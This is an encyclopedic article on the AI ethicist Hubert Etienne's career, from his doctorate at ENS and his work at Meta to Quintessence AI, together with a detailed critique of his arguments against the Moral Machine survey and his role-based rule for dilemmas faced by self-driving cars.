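# Hubert Etienne: career and work in AI ethics, from the École Normale Supérieure to Meta and Quintessence AI

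## Studies, posts and current role

Hubert Etienne is a French philosopher who specialises in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He studied for his doctorate at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris and at Sorbonne Université while working at Facebook AI Research, the research laboratory of the company renamed Meta in October 2021. He later became Meta's lead for the ethics of generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. He had left that post by September 2023. He now runs Quintessence AI, an advisory firm he founded, and chairs the scientific committee of the Paris Conference on AI and Digital Ethics. Most of his research is about self-driving cars or how people behave on social media.

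### The doctorate

In autumn 2019, according to *Hubert Etienne Reviews Ethical Questions Relating to Autonomous Vehicles*, from Oxford University's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, Etienne was completing a PhD at ENS and Sorbonne Université, working as an associate researcher at Facebook AI Research, and serving as a research associate of the centre. He gave a seminar there on 1 November 2019. His doctorate covered both philosophy, in the ENS department, and computer science, at LIP6, a Sorbonne Université laboratory.

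The biographies published by universities, conferences and speakers' agencies do not give the title of Etienne's thesis, his supervisors' names or the date of his defence. Earlier ones describe him as "completing his PhD" and later ones as "Dr".

In a doctoral residency of this kind, a student works at a company while a university remains responsible for the degree. In France, these residencies usually take place under a CIFRE agreement. The company hires the student for three years, an academic laboratory supervises the thesis, and the state subsidizes the company. A contract between the company and the laboratory covers confidentiality and ownership of the results. Facebook's Paris laboratory has taken doctoral students on these terms, though Etienne's biographies don't specify what contract he had.

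A company like Meta mainly offers a philosopher data and engineers. In *A mimetic approach to social influence on Instagram*, Etienne and Charton (2023) could study users' complaints against celebrities' accounts, although other users never see these complaints. Working there also makes research less independent. Etienne and Charton report that Meta's internal review board approved their protocol, and they mention no university committee.

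In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), Etienne explained why he had taken up the doctorate. He wanted answers to some questions in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) and in the theory of action (why people do what they do). He wrote that technology had never particularly interested him and that he had no great wish to change the world. Asking who can act rightly or wrongly led him to ask who can be wronged, and from there to animals and then robots. Philosophy alone didn't satisfy him, and he thought it might do better combined with anthropology, literature, cybernetics and neuropsychology.

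He was also annoyed that some computational scientists, as he saw it, assumed a large dataset was worth more than a brilliant philosophical argument, even if the dataset was badly built. He wanted his work on self-driving cars to warn people against that assumption.

In the same piece he divided AI ethics into two parts. "Defensive ethics" deals with the dangers of AI and included most of the field's questions. "Offensive ethics" asks how to use AI in the right way to improve the world. He argued for the second part on the grounds that ruling out bad options helps avoid the worst ones but can fail to identify the right one. He classed his main research as offensive, which fits oddly with his work on self-driving cars, since its primary goal, by his own account, was to raise awareness of a danger.

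### "Computational philosophy"

The research programme grew out of a mismatch Etienne described in 2021. Machine-learning models and the methods computational social scientists use to analyse data are very complex, but the thinking behind the collection, labelling and interpretation of that data struck him as elementary by comparison. He called this asymmetry his "workspace".

In August 2022 he named the programme in a paper, "Computational Philosophy", for the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society, held that year in Oxford. The paper takes up a single page of the proceedings, according to dblp's *Hubert Etienne*, an entry in a computer science bibliography. Etienne starts from the claim that gathering researchers from several fields around a table achieves little. He argues that they have to develop a common language, understand each other's ways of reasoning and, hardest of all,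 agree on what would make their joint results valid. If researchers from one discipline instead impose their own methods on another's subject, those in the other field retaliate and the chance of working together is lost. His examples of such a backlash included his own attack on the Moral Machine, the MIT online survey that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

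He proposed instead that a philosopher lead a study alongside machine-learning engineers from the outset, and he gave two examples. *Listen to what they say* (Etienne and Çelebi, 2022) examined what Facebook and Instagram users report as false news. In the second example, the Instagram study, Etienne and François Charton looked through a sample of accounts and drew up a classification of influencers. They used it to label 619 accounts, compared the audiences and posts of each class, and then interpreted the figures using René Girard's mimetic theory, which holds that people come to desire things by imitating the desires of others. The theory was meant to explain the data, while the data filled gaps in the theory.

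Etienne planned a third study, on hate speech. The three studies together would support a general account of online interaction, which he hoped to use as the basis for an ethical system for content moderation. As of April 2024, dblp listed no paper of his on hate speech, but its coverage is incomplete and omits his 2021 law-journal article on the Moral Machine.

The claims for computational philosophy grew quickly. In the 2022 paper it is an "approach" that he is developing, in the Instagram preprint of May 2023 it is "a new discipline", and by that September he was signing himself its inventor. The name, at least, is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has had an entry on computational philosophy since 2020, where it means using computers, for instance to run simulations, on philosophical questions. Etienne does nearly the reverse, applying philosophical theories to data about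 social behaviour. His method is recognisable, and he can fairly claim his version of it, but a one-page paper and two collaborations are weak grounds for calling it a discipline.

### Oxford, Hong Kong and the classroom

Of his visiting posts, the one at Oxford is the best documented. The centre has its own account of the 2019 seminar, and the Oxford Talks notice for a lunchtime lecture on self-driving cars, *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, lists the same doctoral and Facebook affiliations. He still held the Oxford post in April 2021, according to his biography in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's report.

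The London Speaker Bureau's *Hubert Etienne*, a page that advertises him to event organisers, credits him with visiting research positions at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia, Montréal, Oxford and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *Dr. Hubert Étienne*, a page from another agency, Cyber Security Speakers, also lists Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. Neither page gives dates or departments, and this promotional copy is the only evidence for the Harvard, Stanford, Columbia and Montréal visits.

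*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) further supports the Hong Kong affiliation, as it lists the Hong Kong university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research at its head. The paper compares eight Chinese principles for AI with seven requirements drawn up by the European Union's expert group, and argues that their similarity is misleading. The European requirements protect individuals against identified harms and set conditions that a system must meet, while the Chinese principles direct developers towards a collective good and ask for continual improvement. In Europe AI "must" be fair, whereas in China it should eliminate prejudice as far as possible. In the paper's clearest example, privacy, the European version protects personal data from both companies and the state, but the Chinese version protects it only from companies and malicious actors.

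Etienne began teaching during his doctorate. By November 2019 he was teaching AI ethics to graduate students at ESCP, a business school. He also taught the subject at ECE Paris, an engineering school, according to AI Summit London's *Hubert Etienne*, a biography from his doctoral years. By April 2021 he was lecturing on AI ethics at Sciences Po and École Polytechnique as well, and on data economics at the business school HEC Paris. He apparently kept teaching the ESCP and HEC courses after leaving Meta, since Normandie pour la Paix's *Hubert Etienne*, a speaker's biography for a peace forum in Normandy, lists both in the present tense.

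The London Speaker Bureau goes further, saying that he "introduced the discipline" of AI ethics "in France" through courses at Sciences Po, HEC and ESCP, though his HEC course is on data economics.

### The post at Meta

Etienne's title at Meta was Global Generative AI Ethics Lead. No biography gives a starting date. Etienne and Çelebi's preprint of October 2022 still listed him at Facebook AI Research and ENS. Etienne (2023) described himself as the "former" holder of the Meta post in *Listen to What They Say*, a summary of that work for the Montreal institute's website dated 27 September. If the preprint's affiliations were up to date, he held the job for less than a year, but affiliations on papers often lag, so he may have started somewhat earlier.

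The London Speaker Bureau, the only source that describes his duties, says he supervised the ethical development of generative AI models and products across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. That would be a very broad remit, and the bureau doesn't say how many people worked for him, which products he reviewed, or whether he could stop one.

It also calls him one of only five philosophers ever to work for a "GAFAM" company (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft), without naming the other four, and says that he started Facebook's research on AI ethics. It credits him with publishing "Meta's first research on misinformation and social influence", which is wrong at least about social influence. Etienne and Charton themselves cite a 2018 paper on social influence in online gift giving, two of whose authors, Eytan Bakshy and Moira Burke, were Facebook researchers. On misinformation, Etienne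 and Çelebi made the much narrower claim that nobody had yet studied the role of the users who report it.

### Quintessence AI

Etienne's September 2023 byline doesn't mention Quintessence AI. By 27 May 2024 he was its chief executive, according to *Artificial intelligence* (Kapur, 2024), an article in the advertising trade magazine *Campaign Asia*. The Normandy forum calls him founder and president. The London Speaker Bureau says the firm advises governments and large companies on AI strategy, regulation and responsible deployment. It also says Etienne has advised the European Commission, the US Federal Communications Commission and France's national committee on AI, but it doesn't say when or on what.

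The firm broadly fits what he wrote in 2021, when he expected three forces to shape AI ethics. Regulation would turn principles such as privacy and transparency into law, leaving ethicists free to work on deeper questions while legal scholars handled those subjects. Education would turn technology workers into engaged employees or whistle-blowers, since they have the information and the position to press their companies. The market had to make ethical behaviour a competitive advantage. Otherwise, he warned, AI ethics might end up as decoration in company brochures about their "yearly charity day". Selling ethical advice to companies depends on the third force. It also exposes him to a charge he made in the same article, that many academics and industry experts on self-driving cars clearly lacked neutrality.

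Kapur's article covers a keynote that Etienne gave to marketing professionals. Etienne opened by telling them that AI had been "a marketing campaign" from the beginning and that its name was a "sexy term" for attracting funding. The claim has some basis, since John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the term in a 1955 proposal that asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money. But the proposal also set out a research programme, which Etienne's description leaves out.

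The rest of the speech was closer to the mainstream of AI ethics. Etienne said that models absorb the biases of the societies their training data comes from. He defended collecting sensitive personal data to make an algorithm fair across communities. This is reasonable, because comparing a system's error rates for two groups requires knowing who belongs to which. He called systems that predict people's personal attributes from their pictures "morally problematic". He also wanted AI whose decisions people can interpret, above all in healthcare and autonomous vehicles, and warned that deepfakes (realistic fabricated video, images or sound) could manipulate public opinion.

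### The Paris conference

Etienne's most visible activity in 2025 and 2026 has been the Paris Conference on AI and Digital Ethics (PCAIDE). He is its founding chair, and Association Executives' *Paris Conference on AI & Digital Ethics reveals new focus areas* describes it as a non-profit initiative under his leadership. The fourth edition took place in June 2026, so the first was in 2023 if the conference has met every year.

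The conference's founders complain that the effects of AI, though central to public debate, are "most often not discussed by the relevant experts", so that decision-makers and researchers end up worrying about different problems, according to *The Paris Conference on AI & Digital Ethics*, an announcement by SCAI, Sorbonne Université's AI centre. The call for papers of 27 October 2025, SCAI's *The Paris Conference on AI & Digital Ethics* (2025), invites specialists from the humanities, the social sciences and computing to combine their methods, an approach that resembles computational philosophy on a larger scale.

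The 2025 edition, at the Sorbonne on 16 and 17 June, took threats to political systems and the rebuilding of trust as its theme. ActuIA's *PCAIDE 2025* announced some forty speakers, among them the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Anne Neuberger, a former White House deputy national security adviser. (The article was paid content, and it gave the names as subject to confirmation.)

For 2026, the conference moved to the engineering school Mines Paris, on 11 and 12 June, and shifted its focus away from politics. Mines Paris – PSL's *Paris Conference on AI & Digital Ethics* lists 45 speakers and four themes: health, work, social interactions and the environment. Etienne was on the scientific committee with the philosopher Sven Nyholm and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, among others. ActuIA's *PCAIDE 2026* announced him as a speaker for the session on AI and work, whose topics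 included who is accountable for a company's decision when an AI system has helped make it.

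## The critique of the Moral Machine, 2019 to 2021

Etienne devoted much of his early research to criticizing one study, the Moral Machine. He presented his critique in a seminar at Oxford in November 2019 and in two journal articles, *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2020) and "The dark side of the 'Moral Machine'" (2021). He objected that researchers had started to treat a survey of opinion as a guide to what self-driving cars ought to do, and that the promise of saved lives was helping carmakers win lenient regulation. His case against the survey is strong, but his case against the safety argument is mostly weak.

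### The trolley problem and the survey

The trolley problem goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the original case, as Keeling (2019) retells it in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, a trolley's brakes fail. The driver can stay on the track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may steer. In a second case, a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. The numbers are the same, but most people think the surgeon must not do it. Foot explained that the driver must choose between killing one and killing five, whereas the surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die. Philosophers use pairs of cases like this to find out what matters morally besides the number of deaths.

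Self-driving cars made the puzzle practical, because engineers have to write the software before an accident happens. In June 2016, researchers at MIT opened the Moral Machine, a website that put such cases to the public. Participants saw two pictures side by side under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one case, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Participants clicked on the outcome they found preferable, and each session had 13 cases.

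Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, varied nine things: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, gender, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Their article gives no total for the participants beyond "millions of people", but the number of users was about 2.3 million. (The figure of 1.3 million that sometimes appears beside the 39.61 million decisions belongs to an earlier, smaller cut of the data.)

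Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors that varied, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Participants had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The team also found three clusters of countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a "Southern" cluster of mostly Latin American countries.

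### From a survey to a voting system

Etienne mainly criticized a later use of the survey's data. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the data to build a program that chooses whom a car should spare. Three of the seven authors had also worked on the survey. The group presented the work at an AI conference in 2018. They reasoned that ethicists have argued for centuries without settling on principles that a programmer could write down, so a machine might rely on an approximation that society accepts. They drew on computational social choice, the study of algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one decision.

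They started with 18,254,285 choices between pairs of outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people. That is 14 choices each, on average. From these they built a model of every voter. The model describes an outcome as a list of numbers $x$ (how many victims there are, their ages and so on) and gives the voter a matching list of weights, $\beta$. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome a score. Since people aren't perfectly consistent, the model adds random noise, and the probability that the voter prefers outcome $X$ to outcome $Z$ is

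$$P(X \succ Z) = \Phi\big(\beta^{\top}(X - Z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Take a made-up voter who gives 0.4 to each extra life spared and 0.6 to sparing the young rather than the old. If the car can spare either three elderly people or one child, the elderly group is ahead by 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the model predicts that this voter will choose it about 58% of the time.

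A car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second, so the team averaged everyone's weights in advance to make one combined model. They proved that, with this kind of model, the option with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under most common voting rules. So when a crash is about to happen, the car can quickly score each option and pick the highest, without holding a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues meant this as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical solution and the law doesn't settle the matter.

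Averaging voters' weights puts minorities at a disadvantage, which Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examined in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Suppose 70% of voters care only about the number of lives and 30% only about age. The averaged model gives number a weight of 0.7 and age a weight of 0.3. When the two considerations conflict, the minority gets its way only if the difference in age is more than 7/3 times the difference in number. If both differences are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that happens in about 21% of conflicts, which is less than the minority's 30% share of voters, even though everyone's weights counted equally.

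### Etienne's objections

The fullest published account of the 2020 paper's arguments is a 2022 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute by Eryn Rigley, then a doctoral student at Southampton. One of the objections she reports is that the voters were disproportionately tech-savvy. This is true, and Awad and colleagues had already acknowledged that their sample was self-selected and warned policymakers against treating it as the final word on what societies want. Only 27% of the users who gave demographic details were women. A fully representative sample would fix this problem but would not answer Etienne's other objections.

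One objection is that the participants weren't reasoning. They gave a first reaction to a picture, and nobody can tell whether a click matched what the person would think right on reflection. Bigman and Gray (2020) gave evidence for this worry in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, where they argued that the apparent wish to treat people unequally came from the survey's format. Participants who thought that a victim's gender or wealth should make no difference couldn't choose that answer. The closest they could get was to follow a blanket rule, such as always staying on course. When Bigman and Gray let people ask for equal treatment, most did. The survey team published a reply in the same issue of *Nature*. Still, if changing the answer options can change the result this much, the clicks are a poor record of anyone's settled moral views.

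The survey could contribute to descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe is right. Etienne's central objection was that it could not support conclusions in normative ethics, which studies what is right.

The Moral Machine researchers could answer that Etienne was attacking a position they never held, since they did not mean the survey to dictate policy. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers, told Libération (2017) that the aim was to anticipate public outrage over certain accidents, and that the team did not want to push legislators into following the results. Rahwan's project page, *Moral Machine*, likewise presents the research as a way to understand what might undermine trust in driverless cars. The *Nature* article says more than once that policymakers need not adopt the public's preferences.

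That defence doesn't quite work, though, because the same article ends by welcoming the chance to decide as a community what is right and wrong, and to "make sure that machines, unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences". Noothigattu and colleagues, who built the voting system, wrote that the website was originally meant to help understand how people decide, and that their own work began when they realised the data could also be used to automate decisions. Their system treated people who had played an online game as "voters" on a question of life and death.

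Before Etienne's paper appeared, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) had argued in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that survey data alone cannot establish what a car ought to do. Summarizing what a culture prefers involves no fallacy, they argued, but a conclusion about what a car ought to do needs a moral premise, which the data cannot supply. They rejected the most obvious premise, that machines ought to reflect people's preferences, because people have often condoned terrible things, including slavery. They also pointed out that the Moral Machine survey left out race. If its designers did so to keep racial prejudice out of the cars, they were already judging some preferences unfit to count and needed to justify counting the others.

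Etienne did not think the number of voters could make up for this. In a line that Rigley quotes, he wrote that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Noothigattu and colleagues, drawing on an earlier paper by Vincent Conitzer and others, held that individual moral mistakes may cancel out in a large group. This can happen, but only under certain conditions. If 1.3 million people judge independently, the majority is almost certain to be right when each person has a 51% chance of being right, and almost certain to be wrong when each has a 49% chance. Aggregation removes errors that differ from person to person but keeps those that people share, such as prejudices about age, sex and status. Etienne's claim is therefore too sweeping about aggregation in general, but it fits this case.

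He also argued that people reason about and debate moral questions rather than settling them by vote, and that they have a right to their own opinion. In the University of Oxford's abstract for his 2019 talk, he called computational social choice a "great danger" for democracies. This seems overstated, since democracies often vote on moral questions such as abortion and assisted dying. Unlike the Moral Machine, though, a referendum follows a public argument, its voters know that they are voting, and courts can protect minorities from the result. His warning is better read as one about votes without deliberation.

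There are good reasons to involve the public. Awad and colleagues argued that even perfect agreement among ethicists would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to buy the cars. This argument concerns acceptance, and it would apply equally to a bad but popular rule. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair go further in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which Hölzer reviewed that December, arguing that the people should decide how to regulate these dilemmas. If they are right, Etienne can't leave the matter to philosophers and needs to explain how the public should take part. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, offer a middle way, in which policymakers test public preferences against ethical principles, then use some and disregard the rest. This approach would probably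 keep the preference for saving more lives and reject the one for saving executives.

Etienne objected that the survey let people decide whom to spare by age, gender and social status, which he considered morally irrelevant. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had taken a similar position in 2017, saying that cars must not distinguish between victims by personal features, including age. Gender and status are easy to rule out, but age is harder because some philosophers think it matters how many years of life a person stands to lose. Etienne needs an argument against them that doesn't just call age irrelevant.

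Trolley cases can still be useful. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes gases that don't exist but helps to explain real ones. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person but saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, and concludes that the difference between killing and letting die matters too. Trolley cases leave out the uncertainty of real crashes, but Keeling replies that a car can't weigh the probabilities of good and bad outcomes until someone has settled which outcomes are good and bad.

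This is a persuasive defence of philosophers' use of trolley cases, but it does little to support the survey. Keeling starts from what most people think about a case, then looks for a principle that explains this intuition and also holds up in other cases, whereas the Moral Machine only counted people's intuitions.

The same problem arises when AI researchers want a benchmark, a standard test of how ethical a system is. In a paper that cites Etienne, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no such benchmark is possible. A benchmark needs correct answers to score against. If those answers are just what most respondents clicked, a high score means that the system agrees with most respondents, which is again a descriptive fact.

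Etienne's argument about responsibility is less convincing. He held that a car is not a moral agent, so the chain of responsibility breaks if it makes the ethical decision. But a company wrote the car's rule and a regulator allowed it, and both had far more time to think than a driver has in the second before a crash. It may even be easier to hold someone responsible for a written rule than for a reflex. The objection is stronger against the voting system, where the manufacturer could point to 1.3 million anonymous voters who never knew they were choosing anything.

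He also blamed the Moral Machine for drawing attention away from other dangers of self-driving cars, such as mass surveillance and hacking by terrorists. In the 2021 article he credited the survey with making the public aware that these cars raise ethical questions, but thought it had narrowed the field to one kind of question. A car with cameras records people on every trip, but it may never face a dilemma like those in the survey. It's hard to show that the survey caused the neglect, though, and the publicity may have helped the other topics too.

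### The argument from safety

Etienne also criticized the claim that self-driving cars will save so many lives that regulators should hurry them onto the roads. According to the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, he said at Oxford that it was morally risky to spread the cars while the dilemmas were still under debate. In an appeal to readers of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's 2021 report, he wrote that many experts on the cars lacked neutrality, and he asked readers to help spread awareness of the problem. He said these experts were using ethics to avoid regulation and distract people from the real issues, which he called "unacceptable". He named nobody in that appeal and gave no examples.

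Examples of exaggeration, at least, are easy to find. In *Selling AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), Bailey and Erickson reported that John Krafcik, then head of the driverless-car company Waymo, had predicted in 2018 that the technology would cut deaths worldwide by 1.25 million a year. That was the total number of people who died in car crashes each year, so self-driving cars would have had to prevent every road death on Earth, including those in countries where hardly anyone could afford one. The survey team plainly hoped that people would adopt the cars, but they declared no competing interests, and their hope doesn't show that a manufacturer was paying them.

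Besides alleging exaggeration, Etienne argued that deploying the cars is not necessarily good, even if human drivers make grave errors that the cars would avoid. Rigley reports three arguments for this.

The first is that the money spent on developing the cars could feed many starving people. Perhaps it could, but so could the money spent on films or faster phones, and banning self-driving cars would not send the investors' money to the hungry.

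The second argument is that self-driving cars will still kill some people, but different people from those human drivers would have killed. Drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, Etienne concluded that the cars would save different people, not more people.

Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region of a million, and that self-driving cars would kill 10, none of whom would have been among the 100. Switching to self-driving cars would save the 100 but kill ten people who would otherwise have lived. That is 90 fewer deaths, whoever the people are. The families of the ten would suffer a loss they would otherwise have been spared. But before the cars arrive, nobody knows who the ten will be. If the danger is spread evenly, each inhabitant's annual risk of being killed falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, so all of them, including the ten, had good reason to welcome the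 change. If killing different people were enough to rule out a safety measure, it would rule out airbags, which have killed some children and small adults in crashes they would otherwise have survived.

Parfit's non-identity problem concerns choices that affect who will come into existence. If a policy leads to different people being born a century from now, and their lives are hard but worth living, it is difficult to say that the policy harmed them, since without it they would never have existed. The problem doesn't apply to road users, because they already exist, and a pedestrian whom a car spares is better off than if the car had killed them.

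A better version of Etienne's point depends on how the risk is distributed. Suppose that 20,000 of the inhabitants are cyclists, that human drivers killed one of them a year, and that the new cars, which are bad at recognising bicycles, kill four. Total deaths still fall from 100 to 10, but a cyclist's annual risk of being killed rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000. The cyclists can fairly complain that everyone else was made safer by putting them in more danger, and the fall in total deaths doesn't resolve that complaint. A regulator should therefore ask for crash figures for each group of road users as well as the total.

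Some such figures now exist. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. On this evidence, the gains reach people outside the car. However, the researchers worked for Waymo, which is the kind of thing Etienne was complaining about, and the study covers too few miles to show much about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would probably have caused fewer than one over 56.7 million miles. Even so, the evidence for the safety argument is much better than it was when Etienne wrote.

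His third argument was that if the cars' decisions undermine ethical principles or the value of individuals, they wrong huge numbers of people every day, including people who never encounter one. A homeless person might reasonably feel insulted to live in a city whose cars rank executives higher, even if no car ever acts on the ranking. But this is a reason to keep such rankings out of the software. A car that ignores wealth, age and sex doesn't insult anyone in this way, so the argument supports Etienne's case against the Moral Machine but doesn't weaken the case for deployment.

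Rigley was also more impressed by the attack on the survey, and found its distinction between descriptive and normative ethics the most compelling part. She thought the paper became weaker when Etienne turned to safety, because he seemed to oppose self-driving cars altogether and to want human drivers to make the ethical decisions. As she pointed out, machines may still have to take part in ethical decisions even if human ethics is hard to put into a form they can read. If a driverless taxi's brakes fail and it can't avoid hitting someone, its software will affect whom it hits. Etienne apparently came to accept this, since he went on to propose his own rule for such accidents.

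## A rule for unavoidable accidents and a test of opinion surveys, 2022 to 2024

Etienne proposed his rule in "A practical role-based approach for autonomous vehicle moral dilemmas", published in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2022. He argued that the legislator, not the car's users, should decide what a self-driving car does when it can't avoid hurting someone. He also wanted the car to respect rights that depend on a person's role in traffic, instead of counting lives or comparing the victims' personal traits.

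### Who decides

A carmaker could avoid choosing a rule by having the car return control to the person inside when a crash is coming. This mostly shifts the blame to that person. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in the three seconds a passenger who is reading might need to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel. A blind passenger or a child can't take over, and carrying people who can't drive is one of the main reasons for building these cars.

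Another option is to let owners set the car's priorities in advance. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that a user could turn from altruism, through impartiality, to egoism. Its advantage is that a particular person makes the choice and can answer for it, but that person also chooses how much danger to impose on strangers, who have no say.

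Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued the same year that choices that are sensible for each owner can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose that a selfish setting lowers its owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million, but adds a total of 3 in a million to the risks of other people in town. Each owner is safer with the selfish setting, whatever the others do, but if all of them choose it, each owner's risk rises by a net 2 in a million. A law that fixes one setting for everybody prevents this.

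Such a law might put buyers off. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon and his colleagues found that people thought it moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but were less keen to buy a car that would do so, especially when they imagined their family on board. They also disapproved of regulations enforcing this behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a law that keeps people from buying them leads to more deaths.

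The obstacle may be smaller than those figures suggest, because the participants were considering certain death. Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl instead asked a representative sample of Germans about driving manoeuvres that shift risk from one road user to another. Their participants were willing to take some risk to benefit others. The obstacle may also be smaller for driverless taxis, because passengers don't have to buy the car.

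Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, divided the decisions differently, among national regulators, manufacturers and buyers. They wanted manufacturers and buyers to keep some moral leeway and to reflect on how they used it. Such leeway is reasonable for choices that mainly affect the person making them, such as accepting a slower trip for a smoother ride. It is much harder to defend for a setting that determines whether a pedestrian lives, where Etienne's answer is better.

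Germany had already passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021. The law requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids the system from weighing one life against another based on personal traits. It leaves open whether a car should swerve and kill one person to avoid killing three.

A legislature also gives the public a part in the decision, which Etienne's attack on the Moral Machine had not done. Legislators vote after a public debate, as citizens do in a referendum, and citizens can remove them afterwards, though carmakers can lobby them.

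### What the car should do

Counting lives makes a bystander's safety depend on how many other people take a risk. The rule is appealing because three deaths are worse than one. But suppose three people run into the road, and the car can miss them only by mounting the pavement, where a woman is waiting for a bus. A car that counts lives kills her, even though she did nothing to bring about the danger. If only one person had run out, the car would have had no reason to leave the road.

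Etienne's alternative starts from what people are entitled to as road users. Their roles on the road are more practical to use than personal traits because a car's sensors can usually detect whether someone is walking or cycling, but not whether they are an executive. The hard part is deciding whose entitlement comes first when two conflict.

The German ethics commission of 2017 held that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it can hit either three pedestrians or a concrete barrier, which would kill its only passenger. Under the commission's principle, it must hit the barrier, because the passenger's trip created the danger and the pedestrians had no part in it. It must also hit the barrier if there are four passengers and one pedestrian. A car programmed to save the most lives would hit the barrier in the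 first case but the pedestrian in the second.

One argument for putting the passenger first comes from *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020), which suggested that passengers may see the car as acting on their behalf and so expect it to favour them somewhat, especially when they risk death or serious injury. A car that never protected them would seem like a "morally superior robot villain", a phrase Evans and colleagues took from the philosopher Derek Leben.

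A car that acts on someone's behalf shouldn't be allowed to do anything that person wouldn't be allowed to do. People may forgive a driver who swerves into a pedestrian to save her own life, because she panicked. An engineer who writes the same response into software months earlier has no such excuse. Passengers can fairly expect the car to protect them in most situations, but they aren't entitled to have it kill a bystander to save them.

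### The Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and her colleagues had developed the Ethical Valence Theory as a rival to both counting and fixed roles. Several of them worked at Sorbonne Université, where Etienne did part of his doctorate. Under the theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a "valence", a weight based on how well they fit criteria chosen in advance, which could include age, profession or being the car's own passenger. In a dilemma, the car responds to the strongest claim.

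The theory doesn't let the car add up claims, so in the barrier example the car would compare the passenger's claim with each pedestrian's separately. At city speeds, a passenger with a seat belt and airbags will often survive a crash that would kill a pedestrian, so the pedestrian's claim is usually stronger and the car hits the barrier. If both would certainly die, the injuries are equal, and the outcome depends on whether the designer gave a higher valence to passengers or to pedestrians.

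Evans and colleagues intended this flexibility, because they wanted a method that could accommodate several moral positions and help test whether the public would accept the result. But it means the theory can't be used to decide a case until somebody has settled the question Etienne was trying to answer. The ban on adding up claims is also hard to reconcile with their statement that the car should satisfy as many claims as possible. If a car must hit either one pedestrian or five, and all six have equal claims, satisfying as many claims as possible means sparing the five, but under the ban their greater number is no reason to spare them.

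The two approaches become more similar once the law restricts the criteria. Evans and colleagues pointed out that the German commission's ban on distinctions by personal features seems to leave only types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians. A valence based on those types is very nearly a role. Evans and colleagues also measure how badly each person would be hurt, which is an advantage because a car shouldn't kill its passenger to save a pedestrian from a broken wrist.

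### The pedestrian who crosses on red

Pedestrians who cross unlawfully are a harder test for a role-based rule, because the result depends on whether breaking the law changes a person's role. A simple count ignores the traffic signal. The Ethical Valence Theory can account for it if the designers include lawful behaviour in their criteria.

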